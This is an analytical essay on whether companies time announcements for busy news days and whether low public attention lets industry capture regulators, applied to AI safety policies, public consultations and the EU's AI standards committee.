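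An earlier working paper by DellaVigna and Pollet, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, also found that companies reported worse results on Fridays, when profits were 45% more likely to fall short of expectations. That looks like companies hiding bad news, but a company in trouble may also need more time to finish its accounts and so report later in the week. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko objected in *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016) that companies that report on Fridays get a weaker response on other days too. If so, part or all of the Friday effect comes from the kind of company that reports then.

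A Friday announcement doesn't hide an event with strong news values. OpenAI announced its dismissal of the three safety researchers on a Friday, and news organizations covered it widely anyway.

### February 24, 2026

On the day of the State of the Union address, Anthropic published the version of its policy that dropped the pause commitment. President Trump spoke that evening for 108 minutes, the longest address to Congress ever, according to Axios' *Trump's night of heroes* (2026). Fifteen networks showed the speech to an estimated 32.6 million viewers, according to Nielsen's *32.6 Million Watch 2026 State of the Union Address* (2026). There was a lot of other news too. PBS's live coverage, *Trump's 2026 State of the Union address* (2026), mentions tariffs that the Supreme Court had just struck down and military action in Iran and Venezuela.

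News pressure was presumably high that day by Eisensee and Strömberg's measure, though nobody seems to have published the figure. It is unclear how much attention Anthropic's policy would have received on a quieter day.

Without the president's speech, Anthropic's policy change would probably not have gained many more articles in its first two days, since several large outlets covered it promptly. TIME had its interview, and Chris Painter of METR had read an early draft, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). So some of the reporting was under way before the president spoke. The speech mostly occupied political reporters and television schedules, while most of the stories about Anthropic came from technology and business reporters, for whom the policy change was clearly newsworthy.

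A company's revised safety policy might make the evening television news on a slow day, but it has almost no chance when the president is about to address Congress. Eisensee and Strömberg found large effects from competing news in this kind of borderline case. Competing news could also have shortened the life of the story. With less of it, a newspaper that ran one article might have run a second the following week, and a senator might have had time to comment. These losses matter because most people never read a technology section.

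The company's dispute with the Pentagon also helped the story by giving reporters a second reason to write about it. Anthropic was rarely out of the news in those months. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) covers six months that began with a 19,000-word essay of warning and ended with a confrontation with the White House. CNN covered Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models on November 30, the day the company announced it. Eadicicco wrote that story, having co-written CNN's article on the February change. CNN therefore covered the company promptly both on the day of the State of the Union and on a day without one.

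Based on the sources, I think the speech made the story somewhat less prominent and shorter-lived, but had little effect on whether it was covered at all.

Crowding out is an even weaker explanation for the lack of attention to the 2025 footnote. Eisensee and Strömberg found that television news is usually quietest in May and June, and the footnote took effect on May 14. May 2025 may have been an exception to this historical average. But it is hard to argue that other news displaced a story that no reporter at a large outlet seems to have considered.

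### What evidence of intent would look like

Anthropic could have known about the speech in advance, since Weissert and Price (2026) had a page on it, *President Donald Trump's 2026 State of the Union address*, ready by February 20. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a safety goal dated February 19, so parts of the new policy were ready before the release. Neither fact shows why the company chose February 24. Companies time announcements around product launches, board approvals, reporters' deadlines and staff holidays, and any date will coincide with something. Giving TIME an interview is a strange way to hide a decision, although it lets a company explain bad news on its own terms.

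Direct evidence of deliberate timing would be a message or testimony in which someone says they chose a date because attention was elsewhere. In the best-known example, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British transport secretary, wrote to colleagues on September 11, 2001 that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The evidence from research on Israel is less specific. FREE Policy Brief (2017), a summary of Durante and Zhuravskaya's work, quotes a speaker describing military planning as saying "we schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily". That shows that planners thought about cameras, and the statistics suggest that they also thought about the news calendar.

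Without such a document, a single date proves nothing, but a pattern across many dates could. A researcher could check whether a company's unwelcome changes fall on busy days more often than its welcome ones. If the company is choosing busy days deliberately, the pattern should appear around events it could foresee, such as the State of the Union or the Olympics, but not around surprises such as earthquakes. It should also be stronger for changes the company could easily have delayed. Evidence that a finished decision sat for weeks until a busy day would help too.

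Anthropic dates every version of its policy, which allows a first check. Six of the revisions between March 2025 and July 2026 took effect on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so there is no sign of a preference for Fridays. But one company's revisions are far too few for a real test. If busy news reduced the chance of coverage from 10% to 6%, as it did for disasters, a researcher would need about 700 decisions on quiet days and 700 on busy ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would require decisions from every large developer and many legislatures.

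### How far these results apply to AI policy

Eisensee and Strömberg's data end in 2002 and cover newscasts of a fixed length. When the Simpson verdict took 16 minutes, other stories lost that time. A website has no such limit, so it can publish an article about AI policy on the same day as a presidential speech. Reporters' time, space at the top of the page and readers' patience are still scarce. Crowding out today may therefore affect how many people see a story more than whether anyone writes it, in which case a count of articles would miss most of the effect.

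Disaster aid decisions are also very different from decisions about AI rules. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 at once, and few people lobby against helping flood victims. Decisions about AI rules are expensive, slow and contested by companies with a lot of money at stake. A few minutes of television could easily tip a decision about disaster aid without affecting one about AI rules. Press coverage might also affect companies differently from governments, because companies don't need votes.

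The Friday results concern investors, who can lose money by missing a profit report and so have strong reasons to read it on Monday. The delayed price response shows that many eventually do. Few people have a financial reason to read a safety framework carefully, so if other news crowds out a story about one during a busy week, the story may never return to the news.

Some overlooked AI policies do get attention later, because a policy stays in force long after the day it appears. OpenAI's altered tax form became news about three months after it was public, whereas a reporter who missed a flood can't cover it as new a year later. For AI policy, what else is in the news on release day probably matters less than whether anybody looks at the document afterwards.

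## Does low public attention help industry capture its regulators?

Companies usually keep track of the rules they have to follow, even when the public doesn't, because those rules affect their profits. Public inattention gives them a chance to influence officials without much resistance. It is harder to establish whether they use that chance to capture the regulator, partly because people call almost any decision that pleases an industry "capture".

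### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that other people could prove wrong, which they call "defeasible"
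- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

People disagree most about what the public interest is. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Critics can then check a regulator's actions against those laws, but this test can't show whether an industry captured the legislature that wrote them. It is also little help on subjects that no law covers.

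Evidence of motive alone does not meet the requirement to show action. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and he expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railroads with age. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the commission did. But Olney's reasoning does show one way that attention and capture could be connected, since he valued a weak regulator because it kept people from demanding a strong one.

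Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a famous alleged case that failed their test for regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter accept that a strict test will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

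Early theories of capture were about companies that wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, has probably become more common. One of their plausible examples is federal banking agencies stopping states from applying their mortgage laws to some banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. The House's proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws would also have used federal power to override state law. Regulators may also adopt an industry's way of thinking without noticing, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies set out to cause it.

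Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak capture by whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose a rule would bring benefits worth $100 million and cost $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. If industry influence reduces the benefits by $15 million, the public still gains $25 million, so the capture is weak. If it reduces them by $50 million, the public loses $10 million, so the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation is weakly captured at worst. In that case, repealing a captured rule would usually make the public worse off.

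### Few winners and many losers

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His examples included state limits on truck weight, which helped railroads, and licenses that keep newcomers out of an occupation.

His reasoning depends on how a policy divides gains and losses. Suppose a rule transfers $100 million a year from 330 million Americans to five companies. Each company gains $20 million, which easily justifies hiring lobbyists. Each American loses about 30 cents, which doesn't justify spending even a few minutes learning that the rule exists. So the public's ignorance may be sensible, and it can arise even when news outlets do their job.

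Stigler also thought researchers should infer a policy's purpose from who benefits. Carpenter and Moss reject this, citing the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income. Some groups will therefore benefit from a regulation whether or not they did anything to bring it about.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that Stigler had described only one kind of regulatory politics. He sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or many.

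| | A few people bear the costs | Many people share the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: organized groups fight each other, as employers and unions do over labor law | Client politics: the winners organize and the losers hardly notice, as with occupational licensing |
| **Many people share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody has to rouse the public against organized opponents, as with car safety laws | Majoritarian politics: most people expect to gain and to pay, as with Social Security |

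Low public attention should matter most in client and entrepreneurial politics, because both involve an organized group facing a scattered public. In interest-group politics, the industry's opponents follow the issue even when the public doesn't.

Passing an AI safety rule takes entrepreneurial politics, because the rule burdens a few developers and benefits almost everyone else a little. Weakening the same rule later is client politics, because the developers gain and everyone else loses a little. Supporters therefore need public attention to pass the rule, while opponents can wait until the public has lost interest to weaken it.

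Scattered groups are not always powerless, however. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull, whose case studies Moss and Carpenter cite, found that consumers organize more often than Stigler's reasoning suggests. Trumbull thinks they gain influence because people see their demands as legitimate.

### The official's calculation

A simple model connects public attention to an official's choice. Suppose an industry wants one decision and the public would prefer another. Siding with the industry brings the official a benefit, B, such as campaign donations, a future job or the avoidance of a lawsuit. There is some chance, p, that the public will notice, and being noticed costs the official C in lost votes or a damaged career. A purely self-interested official sides with the industry when:

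B > p × C

Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2018), in *Special Interest Groups versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, start from similar reasoning about members of Congress. They assume that interest groups always know how a member voted, while voters rely mostly on the news. They quote former congressman Vin Weber, who said that when a company supports a member and cares intensely about an issue that nobody in the district will ever hear of, "the political calculus is quite simple."

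These invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose donations from an industry would raise a member's chance of re-election by 2 percentage points, and a public scandal would lower it by 20. The member breaks even when the chance that the public notices is 10%, since 10% of 20 is 2.

| Chance that the public notices | Expected cost, in points | Benefit, in points | The member sides with |
|---|---|---|---|
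| 2% | 0.4 | 2 | Industry |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | Industry |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 30% | 6 | 2 | The public |

Raising the chance of notice from 2% to 5% doesn't change this member's decision, so a little more publicity might affect only officials who were already close to their break-even point. The industry can also respond by giving more. If it doubles the benefit to 4 points, the member sides with it until the chance of notice reaches 20%.

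Safety rules are especially vulnerable to industry influence. Suppose the public would notice a weakened rule only after an accident, and the chance of an accident is 2% a year. The chance of at least one accident during a four-year term is then about 8%. The member would therefore still side with the industry, even though voters would punish the decision severely if they learned of it.

The model leaves out officials who want to do the right thing even when it hurts them, and those who sincerely agree with the industry. It also fits elected officials better than agency staff, who don't face voters and may fear a congressional hearing more than bad press. Nobody knows the true value of p, so an official who overestimates it will be more careful than the model predicts.

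### Takeover rules and executive pay

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls rule-making on issues that the public ignores "quiet politics". His main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The quote is from *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), the concluding chapter of his book about corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan.

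Much of the book concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Governments decide how far managers can resist, and the four countries chose very different rules. *Quiet politics*, a blog review that quotes the book at length, reports that all four adopted the rules that managers of large companies favored, often despite strong political opposition. Culpepper argues that managers' preferences explain the differences between the countries better than the party in power or the coalition of interests does.

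Culpepper thinks managers won because they could lobby well and because legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. They also sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997, for example, the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive led it, and its members represented pension funds, the Amsterdam stock exchange and companies that issue shares, but not unions. Dutch companies then largely ignored its 40 recommendations. Finance scholars treat the committee as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that it let managers keep their defenses against takeovers, which was what they wanted most.

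Executive pay is his contrasting case. The same managers have an interest in it and bring the same expertise, but the public cares about it, so politicians and reporters have a reason to learn the details. Switzerland is a clear later example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners began an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006, and 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013 despite opposition from business (Morgan and Ibsen 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

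The contrast supports Culpepper's argument, but the difference in outcomes could come from complexity as well as attention, since anyone can understand a chief executive's salary, while takeover defenses are technical. Managers may also find it more embarrassing to defend their own pay than to argue for takeover defenses.

The takeover cases also don't show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Culpepper notes that some countries treat a company as something owners can freely buy and sell, while others see it as a set of bargains among managers, workers and other groups that frequent takeovers would upset. Under the second view, a rule that protects managers might also serve the public. The cases are good evidence that business usually wins contests that draw little public attention, but they don't prove that these wins harmed the public.

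### Votes after a disaster

If public attention affects how officials behave, they should act differently when unrelated events crowd other stories out of the news. Balles and colleagues tested this with 490 recorded votes in the House of Representatives between 2005 and 2014, using natural disasters and mass shootings as the unrelated events. Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief also used events that crowd out other news.

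The study measured how much money each member had received from groups supporting or opposing each bill. It used the share of local political donors connected to groups on each side to estimate what constituents wanted. When a member's funders and constituents disagreed, the member tended to vote with the funders, especially after a distracting event. After such an event, about $42,000 more from groups favoring a bill made a member with conflicting pressures 11 percentage points more likely to vote with them. This is the total effect of the money when attention is low, not the extra effect of the distraction.

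Balles and colleagues found no evidence that House leaders scheduled sensitive votes just after distracting events, so members seem to have taken advantage of lapses in attention without planning for them. A later version, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), extends the data to 666 votes through 2018 and reaches the same conclusion. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2025), in *Pandering in the Shadows*, also found that after natural disasters, news outlets cover politics and individual legislators less and House members side with their donors more often.

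This is the most direct evidence that low attention helps special interests, because disasters are unrelated to the content of the bills. Complexity can't explain the result unless members vote on more complicated bills after disasters. The weakest part is the measure of what voters want, which relies on political donors, a small and unusual group. The studies also concern legislators, who fear losing elections, so the effect on agency staff could be larger or smaller.

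### Where newspapers pay less attention

A disaster distracts people for days or weeks, but some politicians get little coverage for years. Comparing them with well-covered politicians doesn't show the effect of coverage, because reporters may write more about energetic politicians. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) avoids this problem by using the boundaries of congressional districts.

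A newspaper has a strong reason to cover a representative if most of its readers live in that person's district, and little reason if they are spread across ten districts. Newspaper markets depend mostly on where cities are, while district boundaries depend on population and politics, so how well the two match is partly accidental. Snyder and Strömberg scored this match from 0 to 1 and used it to predict coverage.

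Coverage of a representative closely tracked the share of a newspaper's readers who lived in the district. Across 161 newspapers, a paper with all its readers in one district published about 50 more articles a year on its representative than a paper with almost none there, when the typical number was about 100. People in areas where newspaper markets and House districts matched best were also 28 percentage points more likely to name a House candidate than people in areas where they matched worst. That is about the same as the difference between people with some college and people with a grade-school education.

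Their representatives behaved differently too:

- They testified before congressional committees about 46% more often, or roughly 1.5 extra times in each two-year Congress.
- The gap between Democrats and Republicans in their voting records was about 25% smaller, which suggests they followed their party less.
- Their areas received about 10% more federal spending per person.

All these figures compare the two ends of the scale. Between more typical districts, a quarter of the scale apart, the gap in testimony would be closer to 10% and the gap in spending 2% or 3%. When Snyder and Strömberg looked only at counties whose match changed through redistricting, the estimated effect on spending across the whole scale fell to between 3% and 5% and was only weakly significant. They think this is because federal spending changes slowly. The journal version, Snyder and Strömberg (2010), describes the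 same effects on voters and representatives.

Snyder and Strömberg found that people in areas where newspapers and districts match didn't know more about their senators or about which party controlled Congress. This suggests that readers there aren't simply more interested in politics, and that the match affects only what they know about their own representative.

Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the method to state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. Differences in coverage can be arbitrary. In one Wisconsin state senate district, most readers buy papers from across the border in Minnesota, which have little reason to cover a Wisconsin legislator. In the district next door, most buy a local paper with 53% of its readers there. Legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and stayed closer to the views of their district's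 typical voter. But coverage also increased incumbents' advantage in elections, so it doesn't simply make politicians easier to remove.

State legislatures are a better comparison for AI policy than Congress, because most voters know little about what they do. But neither study tests for capture. Testifying for a local harbor project serves the district at the rest of the country's expense. These results show that politicians work harder for people who can see them, but they don't show that unobserved politicians work for industry.

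### When a newspaper closes

Public attention might help keep government borrowing costs down. Investors who buy bonds from American cities and counties demand a higher interest rate if they think the government is badly run. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that the rate on new bonds rose by about 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) in the three years after a local newspaper closed. It rose by 10.6 basis points for bonds that a specific project has to repay, which are easier to misuse.

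The most widely quoted figure, an extra $650,000 per bond issue, assumes a rise of 10 basis points on an average issue of $65 million over ten years. With the rise of 5.5 basis points for bonds in general, the extra cost would be about $360,000.

A declining local economy could close a newspaper and also raise borrowing costs, so Gao and colleagues checked their result in three ways. First, they compared each county with a neighbor of similar population that still had a newspaper. Rates rose 7.3 basis points more where the paper had closed. Second, they compared counties by how many newspapers they had to begin with. After a closure, rates rose 10.3 basis points in counties with few and did not change significantly in counties with many. Third, they used the gradual spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure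 by about 10 percentage points, and the closures it caused raised rates by 4 to 6 basis points.

After closures, public employment also rose by about four people per 1,000 residents, and the county deficit rose by about $53 per person. Governments became more likely to negotiate bond sales with a chosen bank, which generally costs more than having banks compete. This result is the most relevant to capture because a private company may gain at taxpayers' expense, but it doesn't show that banks pushed for the change. Some of the higher borrowing rates may also reflect investors knowing less about a government rather than the government becoming worse.

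Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between states with high and low internet use, so websites didn't seem to replace the lost papers during the study period. They also warn that newspapers can be compromised. If a newspaper fears a company, its reporters can't make officials worry about public notice when dealing with that company. Gao and colleagues cite research on DuPont, a chemical company and the largest employer in its area, where the local press played down a case of toxic pollution.

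### When business wins loudly

Culpepper's claim implies that business should do worse when the public is paying attention. Mark Smith's research on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, largely supports this. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position and found that it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite all businesses are usually large ones that voters also care about, such as taxes. This suggests that the danger of capture is greatest in narrow provisions that matter to one industry and interest few others, including other businesses.

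But business can win even when the public is paying attention. When Swiss voters considered a higher inheritance tax, business groups warned that it would destroy small companies and drive away investment, and voters rejected it. German banks persuaded other businesses and unions that stricter EU rules on bank capital would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened the rules. Morgan and Ibsen, who discuss both cases, think business unity matters. In the British referendum on leaving the EU, most large companies warned of economic damage, but some well-known business owners publicly disagreed, and opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear".

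Public attention forces businesses to persuade people, but they may be good at it. An AI company could win over voters by telling them a rule would eliminate their jobs, an argument it would not have needed to make if a committee had considered the rule with little public attention.

Other research suggests that lobbying money explains less than people assume. American Affairs cites a study of nearly 100 randomly chosen lobbying issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, which found almost no link between money and policy change. This doesn't rule out capture, because American politics strongly favors the status quo, and an industry that benefits from the present rules only has to prevent new ones. The press rarely covers laws that Congress never writes.

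Companies sometimes benefit from government action they didn't ask for. In 2008, governments designed bank rescues, often against the wishes of individual banks, because they feared the whole economy would collapse. The banks had lobbied over regulation in earlier years, but the rescues alone wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. More publicity wouldn't have helped much, since the rescues were already getting wide public attention.

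### Who keeps an issue quiet?

Culpepper's account mostly treats low attention as a condition that business exploits. Morgan and Ibsen argue that salience is "socially constructed", meaning that people's actions make an issue more or less prominent. Business works to keep some subjects off the public agenda, and scandals or excluded groups can put them on it. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Within a few years, leaving the EU had become the main issue in British politics.

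If industry can lower public attention, a link between low attention and industry success may exist because low attention helps companies win, because powerful companies keep attention low, or both. Case studies like Culpepper's have this problem, but the studies of disasters and newspaper markets avoid it because companies don't cause hurricanes or draw newspaper market boundaries to hide bills.

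Culpepper (2021) partly disagrees in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, his reply to a collection of articles that Morgan and Ibsen introduced. He accepts that attention often depends on political circumstances, but says voters in most places care about some subjects anyway, such as immigration, trade, executive pay and income taxes. This seems right, and it implies that publicity will fade faster on a technical subject than on a familiar one. Campaigners could probably make voters angry about a particular AI rule for a month, but keeping them angry for years would be much harder.

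Culpepper also concedes that businesses are less united than when he wrote the book, and that populist politicians have weakened the deference to experts that quiet politics depends on. But he thinks quiet deals continue even when politics is noisy. One article in the collection describes Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government campaigned loudly on immigration and national identity while keeping its arrangements with foreign carmakers out of public debate.

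Low public attention can benefit groups other than industry. In Denmark, leading unions and employers made deals that excluded other unions, whose members sometimes defeated the deals by drawing attention to them. Low attention favors the groups already involved in making decisions, and in AI policy those will often be companies, because they know the most about the technology.

### Expertise can look like capture

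Moss and Carpenter describe research by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on very complex subjects such as finance, where regulators need information that only companies have. As a result, regulators' decisions may favor the industry even when they are trying to serve the public. Such regulation may still sometimes be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

A complex subject can lead regulators to rely on companies' expertise. To an outsider, such an agency would look much like a captured one, because both meet with companies often, borrow their arguments and write rules they can accept. Complexity also makes reporters and voters less likely to follow a subject. Because it can cause both low attention and industry influence, a researcher who finds the two together can't conclude from that alone that one caused the other.

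The right remedy depends on the cause. Splitting power between several agencies may help if officials are trading favors with companies, because companies would have to win over more agencies. It could make matters worse if officials lack expertise, since each agency would have fewer experts and depend on companies even more. McCarty recommends giving regulators' specialists careers and training that do not depend on the industry.

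Direct evidence of capture would be a document showing that an official weakened a rule at a company's request, despite contrary advice. Without one, researchers can look at what happens when an agency gets information from outside the industry. A regulator that relied on companies only because it lacked its own experts should disagree with those companies more often after hiring some. If it hires good experts, ignores them and keeps siding with the industry, capture becomes a much better explanation.

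## Has low attention led to capture in AI oversight?

Companies have better access than anyone else to some of the officials and committees that write AI rules. None of these cases meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, though, because the evidence usually shows who took part but not whether they moved policy away from the public interest.

### Who answers when governments ask

Governments often invite the public to comment on AI policy, and few people do. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, the United States about models whose weights anyone can download, and Colombia about a national roadmap for ethical AI. The researchers listed the respondents, sorted them by how they described themselves, and looked for signs that each government had used the comments.

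| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Roughly one submission for every | 50,000 people | 1 million people | 700,000 people |
| From individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| From companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
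| From universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| From nonprofits | 14% | 5% | 4% |

The Colombian column is not quite comparable, because Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in.

Low awareness probably explains much of the low turnout. All three governments relied heavily on official websites. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened, left the draft out of the announcement, and posted about the consultation on social media five days before it closed. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia tried harder, with a town hall and 11 roundtables that drew 549 participants. Its consultation also overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that used an automated system to claim welfare debts unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have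 made Australians more willing to take part.

Companies did not dominate any of the three consultations. Aaronson and Moreno still describe the American respondents as insiders, and George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) reports that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders. The American figures fit that description only if many of the 241 individuals were insiders, which nobody can check because a third of them were anonymous.

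The governments also made little visible use of the comments they received. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft, although the ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions. Australia did more than the other two governments, setting up a temporary expert group in response to comments and explaining its reasoning.

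These consultations show neither capture nor much influence, because companies can't capture a government through comments that it ignores. But they may be the wrong place to look for either. Colombia consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public.

### Who brings the evidence

Comments to US agencies matter more when an agency is writing a binding rule, because the law requires it to consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines AI policy for signs of this.

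The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms. They kept 40 proposed rules and requests for information, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response, such as a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped form letters, near-duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. In a test set, it found 81% to 90% of the citations the researchers had marked by hand.

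Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but a business comment of typical length cited only about four sources, while a university or civil society comment of the same length cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may be dividing the work.

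The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Self-citation was common, but 38 commenters were responsible for 55% of it. Of these, 13 were civil society organizations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

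Tran and colleagues find little support for the claim that comments alone lead to information capture. I think their evidence is weaker than it looks, because counting citations misses information that only companies have. A developer may describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials have no other source for that information. The study also left out second attachments, such as appended research papers, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Most of what businesses cited was classified as "website", a category that can include anything from a news article to a company's technical report.

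The study also does not measure what regulators did with the comments, partly because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court.

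Business participation in AI rulemaking is well documented, but its influence on the results is unknown, and nobody has shown capture. Some of the proceedings did draw public attention. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments that the study excluded, and one of the form letters came from artists who objected to AI companies training on their work, so people seem to take part when a rule affects their income.

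### The committee that writes Europe's standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers or courts use. For example, it requires their risks to be acceptable but doesn't specify how a company should measure them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply that detail. They gave the work to a committee called JTC 21.

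Once the Commission has approved a harmonized standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want standards that are easy to meet. The EU's highest court has ruled that harmonized standards are part of EU law.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who were described, by themselves or others, as members. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

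The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Self-reporting may also overcount consultants, who sell their expertise and so have a reason to advertise a seat on the committee, though the campaigners saw no reason to think it was biased.

The European Commission gave a different picture in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said an internal questionnaire from March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many people answered. A year earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

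The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. In the campaigners' sample of 143 people, 65 worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If just seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, a majority of the sample would have counted as outside industry. Whether a consultant belongs with industry depends on who pays them, which the committee's rules do not require consultants to disclose.

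The number of members is also a poor guide to who writes the text. One official from a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions before "you realise they all have the same line manager". Some national bodies publish their membership, which is better evidence than LinkedIn. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee, and civil society supplied two of the 89 on the British one.

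The clearest dispute over substance concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told the campaigners that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international version was also the European committee's editor for this item. The standard defines risk as risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

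This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than anything else in this section. The AI Act sets out the public interest in terms that critics can check, and adopting the standard would have moved policy away from it. There is some evidence of industry action, though it is only one anonymous expert's word. The attempt failed after other experts on the committee objected and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, but the dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' sources suspected that companies wanted the delay, though nobody has produced a document that shows it.

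CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman in an annex to the Commission's reply. They cited a rule that working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards. Their examples included the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates and which had about 500 subscribers.

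Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who else was in a meeting or whom they work for. Even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Outsiders therefore can't match a change in a draft to the company that asked for it, as the test for capture requires.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. Losing their knowledge is a fair objection to banning experts with conflicts, but a much weaker objection to publishing those conflicts.

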